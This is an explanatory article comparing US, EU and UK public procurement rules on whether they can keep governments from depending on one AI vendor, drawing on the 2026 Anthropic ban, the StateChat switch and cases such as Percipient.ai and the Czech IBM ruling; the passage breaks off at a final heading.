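# Can public procurement rules stop governments depending on a single AI vendor?

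## What does it mean for a government to depend on one AI vendor, and why does it matter for safety?

Public procurement is the buying of goods and services by governments from private suppliers, under rules meant to keep that buying open and economical. US federal agencies spent over $750 billion on procurement contracts in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* (2026). About 60 percent of that went through the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since 2025). Most federal buying follows one rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR).

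AI is a small but fast-growing part of the total. Dawson, Denford and Desouza find in *Federal AI Spending in 2026* that agencies have committed $7.2 billion to AI contracts, up from $675 million in 2024. If every later order and extension comes through, those contracts would be worth $91.8 billion, with the Pentagon accounting for 98.9 percent of it.

Officials worried about relying on one supplier long before AI, mostly because of price. The worry became more acute in February 2026. The Pentagon had come to rely on the AI company Anthropic, and the two fell out over Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's tools, and the agencies that used them found out how quickly they could do so.

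The State Department had to change the model behind StateChat, an internal chatbot that helps staff with research and drafting. StateChat has reached 62,000 employees in two years, according to the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that pays for IT upgrades. It ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the order came. Free Malaysia Today's *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic* (2026) reported that by March 3 the department was moving it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Staff who had built their own assistants on Claude had until March 6 to choose another approved model. The chatbot kept working, but Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reported that its built-in knowledge now stopped at May 2024, while the Claude version had data from June 2025.

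### Concentration, lock-in and the missing alternative

An agency concentrates its buying when most of its money goes to one company. Concentrated spending can be harmless. StateChat, for example, ran on one company's model and kept running after losing that company within a week.

Vendor lock-in occurs when a buyer stays with a supplier because leaving would cost more than a rival's better offer is worth. Suppose a rival would save an agency $2 million over the life of a contract, but moving would cost $3 million in new software connections, retraining and security checks. A sensible agency stays, and the incumbent (the supplier already in place) can raise its price by almost $1 million before switching becomes worthwhile. *Gaining Leverage over Vendor Lock to Improve Acquisition Performance and Cost Efficiencies* (Wydler, 2014), a study of US defense buying, describes lock-in more loosely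 as a situation in which customers cannot shift to another vendor without substantial cost or inconvenience.

The European Commission's *Against lock-in* (2013) defines lock-in as a situation where a public authority cannot easily change provider after its contract expires, because other companies lack essential information about the system. In a 2011 survey of 244 procuring authorities, at least 40 percent thought changing their IT system would cost too much because many other systems would have to change too. A quarter feared that their information would not transfer. An agency can anticipate these problems because it knows when its contract ends.

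A supplier can also disappear in the middle of a contract. The agency then needs a working alternative, meaning a second supplier's model that is already approved, connected and tested for the same task, so that work can move to it quickly. Lock-in and the lack of a working alternative often go together, but an agency can have one problem without the other. It might be able to change suppliers cheaply over eighteen months but have no other model cleared for immediate use. Another agency might keep a tested back-up model but leave its daily work with the incumbent for years, because retraining thousands of staff would cost more than switching would save.

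In the sense that matters for safety, a government depends on an AI vendor for a task when replacing the vendor would force it to stop the task, or do it unacceptably badly, for longer than it can tolerate.

### The layers

A diplomat who types a question into StateChat, the State Department's AI chatbot, relies on several companies. The system runs on chips, specialized processors that the agency almost never buys itself. They sit in the data centers of a cloud provider, which rents out computing power. The model runs on the cloud, and staff use it through an application. Nextgov/FCW's *State’s AI chatbot journey started with collaboration* (2024) reported that the model came from OpenAI through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Palantir, a data analytics company, was helping to build the interface and connect further language models, Deloitte was analyzing prompts and answers, and a firm called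 Bright Star was auditing the system. Palantir was acting as an integrator, a company that builds the system in which another company's model runs.

That history probably helps explain the speed of the 2026 switch. StateChat started out on OpenAI's technology, and Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025) still described it as running on technology from Palantir and Microsoft. Going back to an OpenAI model meant replacing one layer with something the department had used before. The February order did not require the department to leave Palantir or Microsoft, so the episode does not show how long that would have taken.

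An agency can have several AI models to choose from but no choice in the platform it uses to reach them. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil website opened in December 2025 and offers Google's Gemini. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* reports the addition of two more models. Users who lose access to one of the three can switch to another, but they reach all three through the same website. The California Department of Technology lets state departments buy AI through their existing cloud contracts, and notes that a single cloud provider may sell models from several makers. A department could therefore switch models without changing its cloud provider, but might find it much harder to switch cloud providers.

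An agency can also look diversified on paper while depending on one model. Goodwin and Salem (2026) observe in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* that Claude reached federal agencies through Palantir's platforms, Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's Bedrock service, so an agency with contracts at all three companies could still be relying on Claude alone. Spending records are a poor guide to this dependence because they list contract holders, who are rarely the makers of the underlying models. The firms that Dawson and colleagues list as dominating total contract value (Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC) are mostly integrators and contractors, and none of them is a leading maker of general-purpose language models.

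A government can also depend on the company that owns the platform its AI models run on. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, a platform that the US military uses in targeting. Public money paid for its development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others run inside it, and the Pentagon could replace all of them and still depend on Palantir.

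### How a purchase runs

An American federal purchase starts with a requirement, the agency's statement of what it needs. If the agency already uses one company's product and can describe its need only by naming that product, rivals have little to bid for. The European Commission cites studies in which 16 to 36 percent of invitations to tender, depending on the sample, named a brand.

Next, the agency issues a solicitation, a public invitation to make offers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Federal Procurement Process and Resources* (2023), for a contract above $25,000 the agency usually posts the solicitation on a government website, SAM.gov, with a deadline and the method it will use to judge offers. Officials evaluate the offers and award the contract to one firm, unless the agency needs several suppliers. Agency staff then administer the contract, which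 means checking cost, quality and timeliness and paying the bills.

Many contracts also contain options, which give the government the right to buy more or extend the term on conditions agreed at the start. The agency can use an option without holding a new competition, so one competition can settle the supplier and the price for several years. A statute on solicitations, as published by govinfo, allows an agency to weigh option prices in a sealed-bid contest only if its head has found that the agency is reasonably likely to use the options. When the options run out, the contract expires and the agency can put the work out to competition again, which is called re-competition.

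Two variations matter a good deal for AI. Some contracts fix no quantity and let agencies place orders later. If the government awards such a contract to several vendors, it is called a multiple-award contract, and the vendors compete for each order. The Pentagon also uses other transaction agreements, which fall outside the FAR and most ordinary procurement rules. The federal contract database that the Congressional Research Service used for its spending totals omits these agreements, so the totals understate what the Pentagon buys.

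Wydler argues that the Pentagon usually treats competition as over after the initial contracting, and that the winner then often builds up the advantages of a monopolist. She proposes keeping rivals involved for the whole life of a program.

### Who can challenge an award

A company that believes an agency has broken the rules can file a bid protest. Most protests go to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, but the Court of Federal Claims also hears them. GAO's *FAQs* set out a fast procedure. A company must object to the terms of a solicitation before initial proposals are due, and to an award generally within 10 days of learning the grounds. The agency has 30 days to respond, and GAO must decide within 100 calendar days. If GAO finds that the agency broke a procurement law or regulation in a way that harmed the protester, it recommends a correction, and the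 agency must then say whether it will comply.

Only an "interested party" may file a protest. GAO's *Reference Materials* define this as an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the award of a contract or the failure to award it. An auditor or civil servant who thinks the agency is becoming too dependent on one company has no standing to protest, and dependence is not in itself a violation. The procedure protects rivals from unfair treatment, so it helps against dependence only when a disappointed bidder's complaint happens to coincide with the public's interest in having a choice.

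The rule is especially restrictive when an AI company supplies an agency through an integrator. Percipient.ai, an AI company, wanted its commercial product included in a system that the contractor CACI was running a project to build for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery. CACI built a custom product instead, according to Washington Technology's *Supreme Court lets stand ruling that blocks subcontractors from protesting* (2026). Percipient.ai sued under a clause that covers any alleged violation of law in connection with a procurement, arguing that companies other than bidders could use it. The full U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit (2025) held, with four judges dissenting, that only actual or prospective bidders may protest, whatever the type of challenge. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on January 12, 2026.

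When an agency buys AI through an integrator, it may hold an open competition for the integrator's job, but companies then settle the choice of model between themselves. A model maker that loses at that stage and did not bid for the whole contract cannot protest.

### What a second supplier is for

Competition law for public procurement developed around value for money. The Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026) lists the benefits Congress has hoped competition among vendors would bring: lower prices, higher quality, more innovation and greater public trust. The list does not include continuity of supply or the ability to get rid of a dangerous product. A second AI supplier is supposed to secure four things, only one of which is mainly about money.

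One risk is that supply stops. A vendor may fail, withdraw a product, refuse a customer or, as in 2026, fall under a government ban. The European Commission warned in 2013 that a single vendor could stop supporting a system or some of its features. Such a stop is more abrupt with AI because of how agencies buy it. Officials told GAO that they acquire AI as a service, in which the vendor provides the capability and its outputs on an ongoing basis. An agency can keep using an old copy of a word processor after the maker stops supporting it, but if it reaches a model over a network connection, it has no copy to use once the vendor cuts off access.

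Depending on one vendor also weakens a government's bargaining power over price and terms. Wydler cites a RAND study in which a second source for the Tomahawk missile saved an estimated $630 million, while reliability rose from roughly 80 to 97 percent. She argues that even a small second source, funded at 5 to 10 percent of the main contractor's costs, keeps pressure on the main contractor. This applies only loosely to AI. A buyer can move orders between two factories that build the same missile, but two language models give different answers to the same prompt and need separate testing. On price, a European Commission study found that doubling the number of bidders lowered contract values by around 9 percent. Terms may matter more than price for AI, since they settle who may test a model, what the vendor may do with government data, and which uses the vendor can forbid. But a government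 with several suppliers can also more easily refuse a restriction that a vendor regards as a safeguard.

A second supplier should also leave an agency free to drop a model that turns out to be unsafe or compromised. A hidden flaw or a successful attack may give no warning, and an agency that depends on the model has to keep using it while it looks for a replacement. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that bars a supplier from covered government work on security grounds. Goodwin and Salem argue that if Claude had really posed the alleged risk, the government would have been badly placed to respond. They also point out that nobody can reliably identify code written with Claude's programming tool afterwards, so removing the model would not remove that code. They take the six-month phase-out as a sign that institutional pressure, more than real concern about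 security, drove the ban. But the Pentagon may simply have been unable to leave any faster.

The remaining purpose is to limit one company's power over the state. Opponents in the Anthropic dispute nearly agree on this. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the rules of the US military could not lie "in the hands of one private company," as Toh and Mullins report. Goodwin and Salem think the public should worry that Anthropic's resolve, and no law, stood in the Pentagon's way, but they also object that a single private firm can now destabilize critical functions of government. The two sides differ over who should hold the power instead. Michael objected to a vendor constraining the military, while Goodwin and Salem want Congress and the career civil service to constrain both the vendor and the military.

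### A test, and three tools to put to it

For all four purposes, the practical question is whether an agency can move a live task to another supplier before the disruption causes real harm. That depends on how long the move takes, including security approval, connection to the agency's data, testing and retraining, and on how long the task can wait or run at lower quality. The answer can differ by task, since the same agency may be able to switch in time for drafting memos but not for analyzing intelligence.

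StateChat moved to another vendor in about a week, and an assistant with older knowledge was tolerable for office work. But Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported the Pentagon's chief AI officer as saying that it would take more than a month even to start the transition from the Anthropic tools then used in military operations in Iran.

The ordinary purchasing process is also too slow to rescue an agency that has no alternative ready. A single bid protest at GAO can take 100 days, on top of the time needed to write the requirement, invite offers and judge them. Procurement law therefore has to help before the agency loses its supplier.

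Governments have three main procurement tools for reducing dependence on one AI vendor. Competitive tendering lets rival companies bid for the original contract. Re-competition reopens the bidding when that contract ends. A multi-vendor requirement obliges an agency to keep more than one supplier during the contract, often through a multiple-award contract or its near-equivalent in Europe, the multi-supplier framework agreement. Only the multi-vendor requirement is designed to have a second company in place when the first one fails, and even then the agency may have a contract with the second company but never have connected that company's model to its systems.

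## What do US federal rules require?

Under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, federal agencies must normally buy through "full and open competition," which means that every responsible source may make an offer. A responsible source is a company with the money, capacity and record to do the work. The FAR turns the statute into instructions for contracting officers, the officials with authority to sign contracts. Most are in Part 6, its chapter on competition.

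The rule protects the chance to bid, so an agency that advertises a contract properly has held a full and open competition even if only the incumbent makes an offer. Part 6 also doesn't cover many purchases, including small purchases under simplified procedures, changes within a contract's existing scope, the use of priced options that officials evaluated in the original competition, and the Pentagon's other transaction agreements.

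### The exceptions

An agency may skip full and open competition for any of seven reasons:

- Only one responsible source can supply what it needs.
- The need is so urgent that the government would suffer serious injury if the agency had to invite everyone.
- The agency has to pick a particular company to keep a supplier available for national emergencies, to preserve a research capability, or to hire an expert for a legal dispute.
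- A treaty, or a foreign government that is paying for the purchase, dictates the supplier.
- A statute authorizes or requires buying from a particular source.
- Disclosing what the agency needs would compromise national security.
- The agency head decides that competition is not in the public interest, and tells Congress at least 30 days before the award.

An agency cannot justify limiting competition by citing its own lack of planning or a worry that its funds will expire. GAO explained the planning rule in its 2006 eFedBudget protest decision. According to the decision, as quoted in *Key Case Law Rules for Government Contract Formation*, planning need not be successful or error-free, but it must be reasonable.

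The urgency exception matters most to an agency that suddenly loses its AI vendor. The agency could probably buy a replacement without a full competition, though it would still have to seek offers from as many companies as practicable. The new contract could last only as long as the agency needed to meet the emergency and hold a full competition, and no longer than a year unless the agency head found exceptional circumstances. The exception would speed up the purchase, but the agency would still need time to get security approval for the replacement, connect it to its systems and test it. It is unclear how GAO would treat an agency that had known for years that it relied on one model and then called its loss an emergency.

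### When the incumbent counts as the only source

A sole-source award is a contract that an agency gives to one supplier without competition, under one of these exceptions. The "only one responsible source" exception looks too narrow to cover most AI. For example, an agency that wants a chatbot can choose from several companies that sell capable language models.

But Part 6 also covers follow-on contracts, which continue work begun under an earlier contract. If an agency needs more development or production of a major system or highly specialized equipment, it may treat the original supplier as the only source when hiring another would probably cause unacceptable delays or duplicate substantial costs that the government could not expect to recover through competition.

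In the earlier example, a rival would save the agency $2 million over the life of a contract, but moving would cost $3 million. If the whole $3 million would go on rebuilding software connections and repeating security checks that the agency has already paid for, competition would recover only $2 million of it. For the right kind of purchase, the agency can then argue that the same cost that keeps it with the incumbent also legally justifies awarding the incumbent the next contract without inviting the rival to bid.

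The argument for this rule is that taxpayers should not pay for the same work twice to satisfy a procedure, which is hard to dispute for a single contract. But the calculation includes only money and delay. It leaves out other benefits of a second supplier, which might keep a service running in a crisis or leave the agency free to drop an unsafe model. Also, by the time a follow-on contract is due, the agency has already made the choices that created the cost, perhaps by letting the supplier build every connection in its own format.

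Civilian agencies can use the follow-on rule only for supplies, while the Pentagon, NASA and the Coast Guard can also use it for highly specialized services. This matters for AI because agencies mostly buy it as a service. Even at the Pentagon, a standard chatbot subscription would be hard to present as highly specialized, though a targeting platform with years of custom work would be much easier.

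A supplier may also be the only possible source because it controls the necessary data, patents or secret processes. Under the codified Part 6, such control can support a sole-source award but does not justify one by itself.

### Brand names

An agency can also shut out rivals by how it describes what it needs. If it asks for a product by name, or for a feature that only one manufacturer offers, the purchase does not count as full and open competition, however many sellers the agency invites. For example, if an agency asks for licenses to one named AI model and five resellers bid, it will get the same model whichever bid it accepts.

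The agency may still require a particular brand if it justifies the choice in writing and posts the justification with the solicitation, where rivals can read it before they bid. It needs no justification if it asks for a "brand name or equal," because other companies can then offer equivalents. The rule is harder to apply to a requirement that names no brand but favors the incumbent in practice, such as a demand that the new model work immediately with software that so far works only with the incumbent's model.

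### Who signs

For most sole-source awards, the contracting officer must write a justification that describes the need, names the exception, reports the market research, and lists the companies that expressed interest in writing. If the agency relies on the follow-on rule, the justification must also estimate the duplicated cost and explain the estimate. Every justification must also describe any steps the agency may take to remove barriers to competition before it next buys the same thing. This is the closest the justification comes to a plan for ending dependence, but the agency can state that it plans no such steps.

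The contract's estimated value, including all options, determines who approves the justification:

| Estimated value | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Up to $900,000 | The contracting officer |
| Over $900,000, up to $20 million | The advocate for competition |
| Over $20 million, up to $90 million ($150 million at the Pentagon, NASA and the Coast Guard) | The head of the procuring activity, the office that does the buying |
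| Above that | The agency's senior procurement executive |

Every agency must appoint an advocate for competition to challenge barriers to it. All the officials in the table work for the agency that wants the contract, so the approval is an internal check. The agency must usually publish the justification within 14 days of the award, unless doing so would compromise national security. That exception may cover some of the most sensitive military AI.

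### How long a contract lasts, and how many companies hold it

A competition protects a buyer less as the contract ages. Under the older FAR, a service contract's first term and options together could usually not exceed five years. Section 17.204, which set this limit, exempted information technology contracts, so the limit always restricted AI purchases less than it appeared to.

The FAR overhaul that began in 2025 has loosened the limit further. According to Mondaq's *FAR Overhaul Series FAR Part 17 Special Contracting Methods*, contracting officers may now set option periods that run past five years unless their agency forbids it. The five-year limit remains for "multi-year" contracts, in which the government buys several years' worth at once without using an option each year. An agency can decline to use its options, but if it keeps using them, rivals may wait much longer than five years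 for the next competition.

When an agency sets up a large contract under which it will place orders over time, contracting officers must prefer to use several suppliers where practicable. If the contract is worth more than a set sum, in recent years $100 million or more, the agency needs a written finding before it can give the whole contract to one company. One permitted ground is that the expected orders are so closely connected that only a single source can "reasonably" perform them. Oracle challenged the Pentagon's decision to give its JEDI cloud contract to a single company.

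The Pentagon's supplement to the FAR, in *216.504 Indefinite-quantity contracts* (2026), replaces "reasonably" with "efficiently" in this test, and the senior procurement executive makes the finding. The Pentagon's test is probably easier to pass. A second AI company might do the work reasonably well but less efficiently, because the Pentagon would have to connect and test two models.

When several companies hold the same ordering contract, the agency must normally give each of them a fair chance at each order. But federal law lets it give an order directly to one company as a "logical follow-on" to an earlier order that it awarded competitively. The company that wins the first order can therefore keep receiving related ones, even though its rivals hold the same contract.

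### Enforcement, and the Percipient.ai case

When an agency awards a contract without competition, a rival that would have bid can protest and challenge the agency's estimate of duplicated costs or delay. A protest can also help an incumbent that has lost a competition. When GAO notifies an agency of a timely protest, the agency must generally hold the award or stop the work until GAO decides. If the agency cannot do without the service, it may have to extend the incumbent's contract for a few more months.

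Orders under an existing contract are harder to challenge, because GAO can hear most protests against them only if the order is worth $10 million or more.

*Percipient.ai v. United States*, the dispute over CACI's system for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), concerned a rule that applies after a contract is awarded. The system included computer vision, software that recognizes objects in images. *Fed. Circ. Says AI Co. Not 'Interested Party' In Bid Protest* (Lyskawa, 2025) put the procurement at $376.4 million. By statute, agencies must prefer commercial products that meet their needs. Percipient.ai argued that NGA broke this rule by not considering its software fairly. The company had neither bid for the work nor joined a bidder's team (Pillsbury, *No Bid, No Protest*).

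Percipient.ai relied on the last clause of a sentence that also lets an "interested party" object to a solicitation or an award, so the judges had to decide whether "interested party" covered the same companies throughout the sentence (Crouch, 2025, *Non-IP En Banc*). A three-judge panel of the Federal Circuit sided with Percipient.ai in June 2024 (Bartolanzo, 2025, *En Banc Federal Circuit Decision Reaffirms That Only Actual or Prospective Offerors*).

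The full court reversed that result on August 28, 2025, by seven votes to four, keeping the existing limits on who may sue, according to the law firm Wiley's *Federal Circuit Holds En Banc That Only Actual or Prospective Bidders* (2025). Judge Clevenger had already argued for a narrow reading, warning that thousands of subcontractors might otherwise sue and slow down major programs, according to Blank Rome's *Federal Circuit Clarifies “Interested Party” Status in Percipient.ai v. United States*. Judge Stoll argued for the dissenters that "interested party" should cover any "party with an interest in any alleged violation." LexBlog quotes their view that only this reading gave real meaning to the whole sentence.

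Unless Congress changes the statute, the majority's reading leaves enforcement of the preference for commercial products mostly to agency officials, auditors and Congress once an agency has hired an integrator. The integrator has no reason to complain about using its own product, and losing bidders for the main contract will often have no direct stake in which component the winner chose.

### The overhaul that began in 2025

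In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14275, which started a rewrite of the whole FAR. The FAR Council, the body of federal agencies that issues the regulation, published new text part by part. Agencies then adopted it through class deviations, which let them depart from the codified regulation for categories of purchases. Nearly all agencies now use the new text, but the old text is still the codified regulation.

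The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, said that the new Part 6 drops examples of when to use certain exceptions, and that these might move to non-binding guidance. The statute and all seven exceptions remain, but some of the deleted text had limited the exceptions. The table compares the codified text with the version in the Department of Energy's *Part 6* (2025) and adds two changes outside Part 6.

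| Rule | Codified FAR | Overhauled text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping an alternative source | 6.202 | 6.102-1 | None |
| Only one responsible source | 6.302-1 | 6.103-1 | Omits the warning that control of data or patents is not enough by itself |
| Follow-on work | 6.302-1(a)(2) | 6.103-1(c)(2) | Same two tests, looser wording |
| Brand names | 6.302-1(c) | 6.103-1(d) | Shorter |
| National security | 6.302-6 | 6.103-6 | Omits the warning not to use the exception merely because a purchase is classified |
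| Justification and approval | 6.303 and 6.304 | 6.104 | Omits the explanation of why the agency has no specifications that rivals could bid on |
| Length of options | 17.204 | Subpart 17.2 | No general five-year ceiling |
| Adding or removing suppliers during a multiple-award contract | No equivalent section | 16.504-4 | New |

The new wording of the follow-on rule omits the words "to any other source," which looks like a drafting error. Read literally, the rule now requires the follow-on contract itself to cause the duplication or delay. The omission probably has no effect, because the underlying statute still has the old meaning.

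The new section on adding suppliers could reduce dependence on a single vendor. According to the Department of Homeland Security, it authorizes agencies to add contractors to a multiple-award contract, or remove existing ones, while the contract is running. AI companies rise and fall faster than most suppliers, and an agency could now admit a new one before the contract expires, though it would still have to choose to do so.

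In June 2026, the government began formal rulemaking by publishing a proposal and inviting comments. The proposed Part 6 would let contracting officers at the Pentagon, NASA and the Coast Guard approve sole-source awards of up to $10 million themselves, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). The limit at other agencies would stay at $900,000. A $9 million sole-source AI contract at the Pentagon would then no longer need approval from the advocate for competition. Wiley attributes the increase to Congress's defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026.

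The June proposals would also strengthen protests that companies make to the agency rather than to GAO or a court. A company that requested a higher-level review could receive a redacted copy of the agency's evaluation. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* (2026) adds that agencies would aim to decide within 35 days, and that the Council is skeptical of "disruption" protests by incumbents.

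Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) reports that by late September the Council had proposed eight of the twelve rules it needs to replace the whole FAR. The second batch included Part 16, on ordering contracts, and Part 17, on options. Comments on that batch closed on October 19, and the Council had given no date for final rules.

### What the FAR leaves out

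The FAR does not cap the share of an agency's spending or work that can go to one company, and it does not require the agency to keep a second supplier ready. Its competition tests apply to individual purchases or classes of purchases, so an agency could hold ten fair competitions, hire ten different integrators, and end up with the same company's model in all ten systems without anyone breaking a rule.

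The FAR lets the government end most contracts for its own convenience, and the proposed Part 40 would collect the bans on certain suppliers and products, including TikTok and some foreign drones, in one place. An agency can therefore be required to drop a supplier without ever having been required to prepare a replacement.

Several documents outside the FAR address parts of the problem. The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 relates to the use of several AI vendors. In Memorandum M-25-22, the White House budget office tells agencies to prevent vendor lock-in when they buy AI (McCarter & English, *Flag On The Field*, 2026). GSA took comments until August on a draft clause for buying language models, which Robles (2026) covers in *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*.

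Part 6's strongest tool against dependence is the power to establish or maintain an alternative source. An agency head may exclude a particular company from a purchase, even the current supplier, and let the others compete. One permitted reason is to ensure the continuous availability of a reliable source. An agency that ran everything on one company's model could use this power to buy a second model from another company. The agency head or a designee must sign a separate finding for each purchase. No rule requires an agency head to use the power, even if the agency depends on a single vendor.

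## What do European rules require?

Like the FAR, European procurement law starts from the idea that a public body should advertise its contracts and choose among the companies that respond. The two systems differ most once an incumbent is in place. A public body in the EU that wants to skip competition because only one company can do the work may have to prove that it did not create that situation.

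The main law is Directive 2014/24/EU, whose rules each of the 27 member states writes into its own national law. It covers most purchases by ministries, agencies and local councils above certain values. Separate directives cover utilities, concessions, and defense and sensitive security purchases. A tax office's chatbot would normally fall under the main directive, but a military targeting system would not.

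### Describing, dividing and timing a contract

In an open procedure, the authority publishes a notice and any company may bid. In a restricted procedure, any company may ask to take part, but only those on the authority's shortlist may bid. Three more procedures allow negotiation or the development of something new.

Under Article 42, an authority describing what it wants to buy may name a brand, a patent or one maker's process only if the subject of the contract justifies this or no other description would be precise enough. If precision is the reason, the authority must add the words "or equivalent," and a rival can then win by proving that its product does the same job. The previous directive had much the same provision, but authorities still often named brands in their invitations to tender.

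Under Article 46, an authority that does not split a contract into smaller lots must explain why. An authority that does split one may limit how many lots a single bidder can win, if it announces the limit in advance. The Directive's preamble mentions preserving competition and ensuring reliability of supply as reasons for such a limit. Suppose a ministry splits its AI purchase into drafting, translation and document search, and lets each bidder win only one lot. It will have three vendors, but if the translation vendor fails, the other two have contracts for different tasks, and the ministry has no working alternative for translation.

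A multi-supplier framework agreement suits that problem better because several companies can hold it for the same task. The authority either awards each order under terms that already determine which company gets it or asks the companies to compete again. Article 33 limits a framework to four years, except in special cases that the authority must justify. The limit covers only the period in which the authority can place orders, so an order placed in the final month may run well past it. The Directive sets no general maximum length for ordinary contracts.

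### Staying with the incumbent without a new tender

Article 32 lists the cases in which an authority may use a "negotiated procedure without prior publication," which means approaching one or more companies directly. Awarding a contract to a single company this way is the European form of a sole-source award. Article 72 lets an authority change a contract that is already running. Together, the two articles give an authority that is locked in to a vendor several ways to keep that vendor.

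| Route | What it covers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Only one possible supplier, because of technical reasons or exclusive rights: Article 32(2)(b) | Supplies, services and works | No reasonable alternative exists, and the authority has not artificially narrowed its requirements |
| Extra deliveries from the original supplier: Article 32(3)(b) | Supplies only | Another supplier's product would be incompatible or disproportionately hard to run; generally three years |
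| Repeat of similar work: Article 32(5) | Services and works | The authority announced the possibility in the original tender; three years from the original contract |
| Additions to a running contract: Article 72(1)(b) | Supplies, services and works | No more than 50 percent of the original value per change |
| Small changes: Article 72(2) | Supplies, services and works | Under 10 percent of the original value, or 15 percent for works |

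The single-supplier route is less strict than it looks. Under the preamble, the technical reasons for using it can arise from a need for interoperability, meaning that the new product must work with what the authority already has. Most locked-in buyers could make that argument.

The route for extra deliveries suits hardware. A ministry that owns servers with one maker's AI chips could buy more of the same chips if a rival's chips would need different software and be disproportionately hard to maintain. The text does not make this depend on who caused the incompatibility. However, an authority that uses a model over a network is normally buying a service, so it probably cannot use this route to add chatbot accounts.

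Article 72(1)(b) gives the buyer of an AI service more freedom to stay with its existing contractor. An authority may add services from that contractor if they have become necessary, if economic or technical reasons rule out a change of contractor, and if a change would cause significant inconvenience or substantially duplicate costs. This is close to the American follow-on rule. Additions are capped at 50 percent of the original contract's value, but Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026) explains that the cap applies to each one separately. A €10 million contract could grow by €5 million and later by another €5 million, doubling in size without a new tender. The authority must publish a notice of each addition and must not use a series of them to evade the Directive.

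An authority that suddenly loses its AI vendor could also rely on extreme urgency. Article 32(2)(c) requires that the authority could not have foreseen the events and did not cause them. The authority would not have caused its vendor's collapse, but years of known reliance on one model could weaken its claim, as they could under the FAR.

### The Czech tax system

The article on exclusive rights contains no condition about who caused the problem, but the EU's highest court added one in January 2025, in case C-578/23.

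The Court of Justice of the EU's *Česká republika* (2025) concerned an information system for the Czech tax authorities. The Czech finance ministry hired an IBM company to create it in June 1992, under a contract that let IBM keep the rights to the source code, the human-readable program that anyone maintaining the system would need. In 2016 the ministry's successor in tax matters, the General Finance Directorate, awarded IBM's Czech subsidiary a maintenance contract worth about €1.3 million without a tender. The Czech competition authority found in 2017 that this was an infringement. In the United States, such a regulator could not have filed a bid protest.

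The Directorate argued that it had not created the exclusivity. It claimed that IBM was the only company able to provide the service in 1992, and that IBM refused to transfer the copyright when the Directorate later tried to free itself from its "dependence." It also argued that the system would have become unusable without the maintenance contract, and that buying a new system would not have been financially reasonable. The competition authority replied that it was obvious in 1992 that the system would need maintenance.

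An authority already had to prove that there were technical reasons or exclusive rights connected with the contract, and that these made it absolutely necessary to choose one particular company. The Court added that the authority must also prove that it is not responsible for the exclusivity. The Court acknowledged that the directive expressly required this only in cases of urgency, but reasoned that courts must read exceptions strictly and that the law's main purpose is to open contracts to competition.

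Exclusivity is attributable to an authority if, for example, it could have achieved what it wanted without creating the exclusivity, or later had "real and reasonable means from an economic point of view" to end it. Intention does not matter, so an authority that became dependent unintentionally can lose the exception as easily as one that planned to shut out rivals.

The Court held that an authority does not lose the exception merely because it signed the original contract before EU procurement law applied to it. This partly helped the Directorate, because the Czech Republic joined the EU only in May 2004. But the Directorate's conduct after accession also mattered. Almost twelve years passed between accession and the start of the 2016 procedure, and the Czech Supreme Administrative Court observed that the tax administration could have held a tender for a new system during that time. The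 EU court left it to the Czech court to decide whether the Directorate had reasonable means to end its dependence on the original supplier.

The ruling interprets the 2004 directive because the Directorate started its procedure seven weeks before Directive 2014/24/EU replaced it. The exception is almost the same in both. However, the newer directive's preamble rules out using the exception when the authority created the exclusivity "with a view to the future procurement procedure," so a vendor's lawyer could argue that an authority loses the exception only if it created the exclusivity intentionally. This argument seems weak, since the Court's reasons for a strict reading of the exception apply equally to the newer law.

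The American follow-on rule depends on how much money the government would waste by switching. The Czech ruling also depends on how the government came to be in that position. A ministry that signs with an AI vendor today is subject to EU law from the start, so it cannot use the 1992 defense. If it lets the vendor own every connection to its data and does nothing about this for ten years, it may be unable to renew lawfully without a tender. But the ruling gives the ministry no way out at that point. The Czech tax authority still needed its system maintained, whoever was to blame, and only IBM had the rights to the code.

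### The UK after Brexit

The UK replaced its EU-based rules with the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025. Gowling WLG's *Procurement Reform* (2026) calls it the most significant change to British procurement law in over 30 years, but the grounds for a sole-source award are familiar. An authority may award a contract directly to one supplier if exclusive rights or technical reasons leave no reasonable alternative. Like the Directive, the Act expressly rules out problems of the authority's own making only when the authority relies on urgency. The Czech ruling came after Brexit and does not bind British courts, so a British authority may find it easier to justify a sole-source award by a dependence it created.

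The Act is also less strict about extra purchases. Its exception for avoiding incompatible replacements and extensions covers services as well as goods, so a British authority could try to use it to buy an AI service, which the Directive would probably not allow. However, the authority must normally publish a notice before it makes a sole-source award, which gives rivals a chance to object.

In the UK, an ordinary framework usually lasts up to four years, but an "open framework" can last eight if the authority reopens it to new suppliers, the first time within three years. This is useful in a fast-moving market because an AI company founded after the framework began could join it. The overhauled FAR also allows late entry but leaves the timing to the agency.

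### The proposed Public Procurement Act

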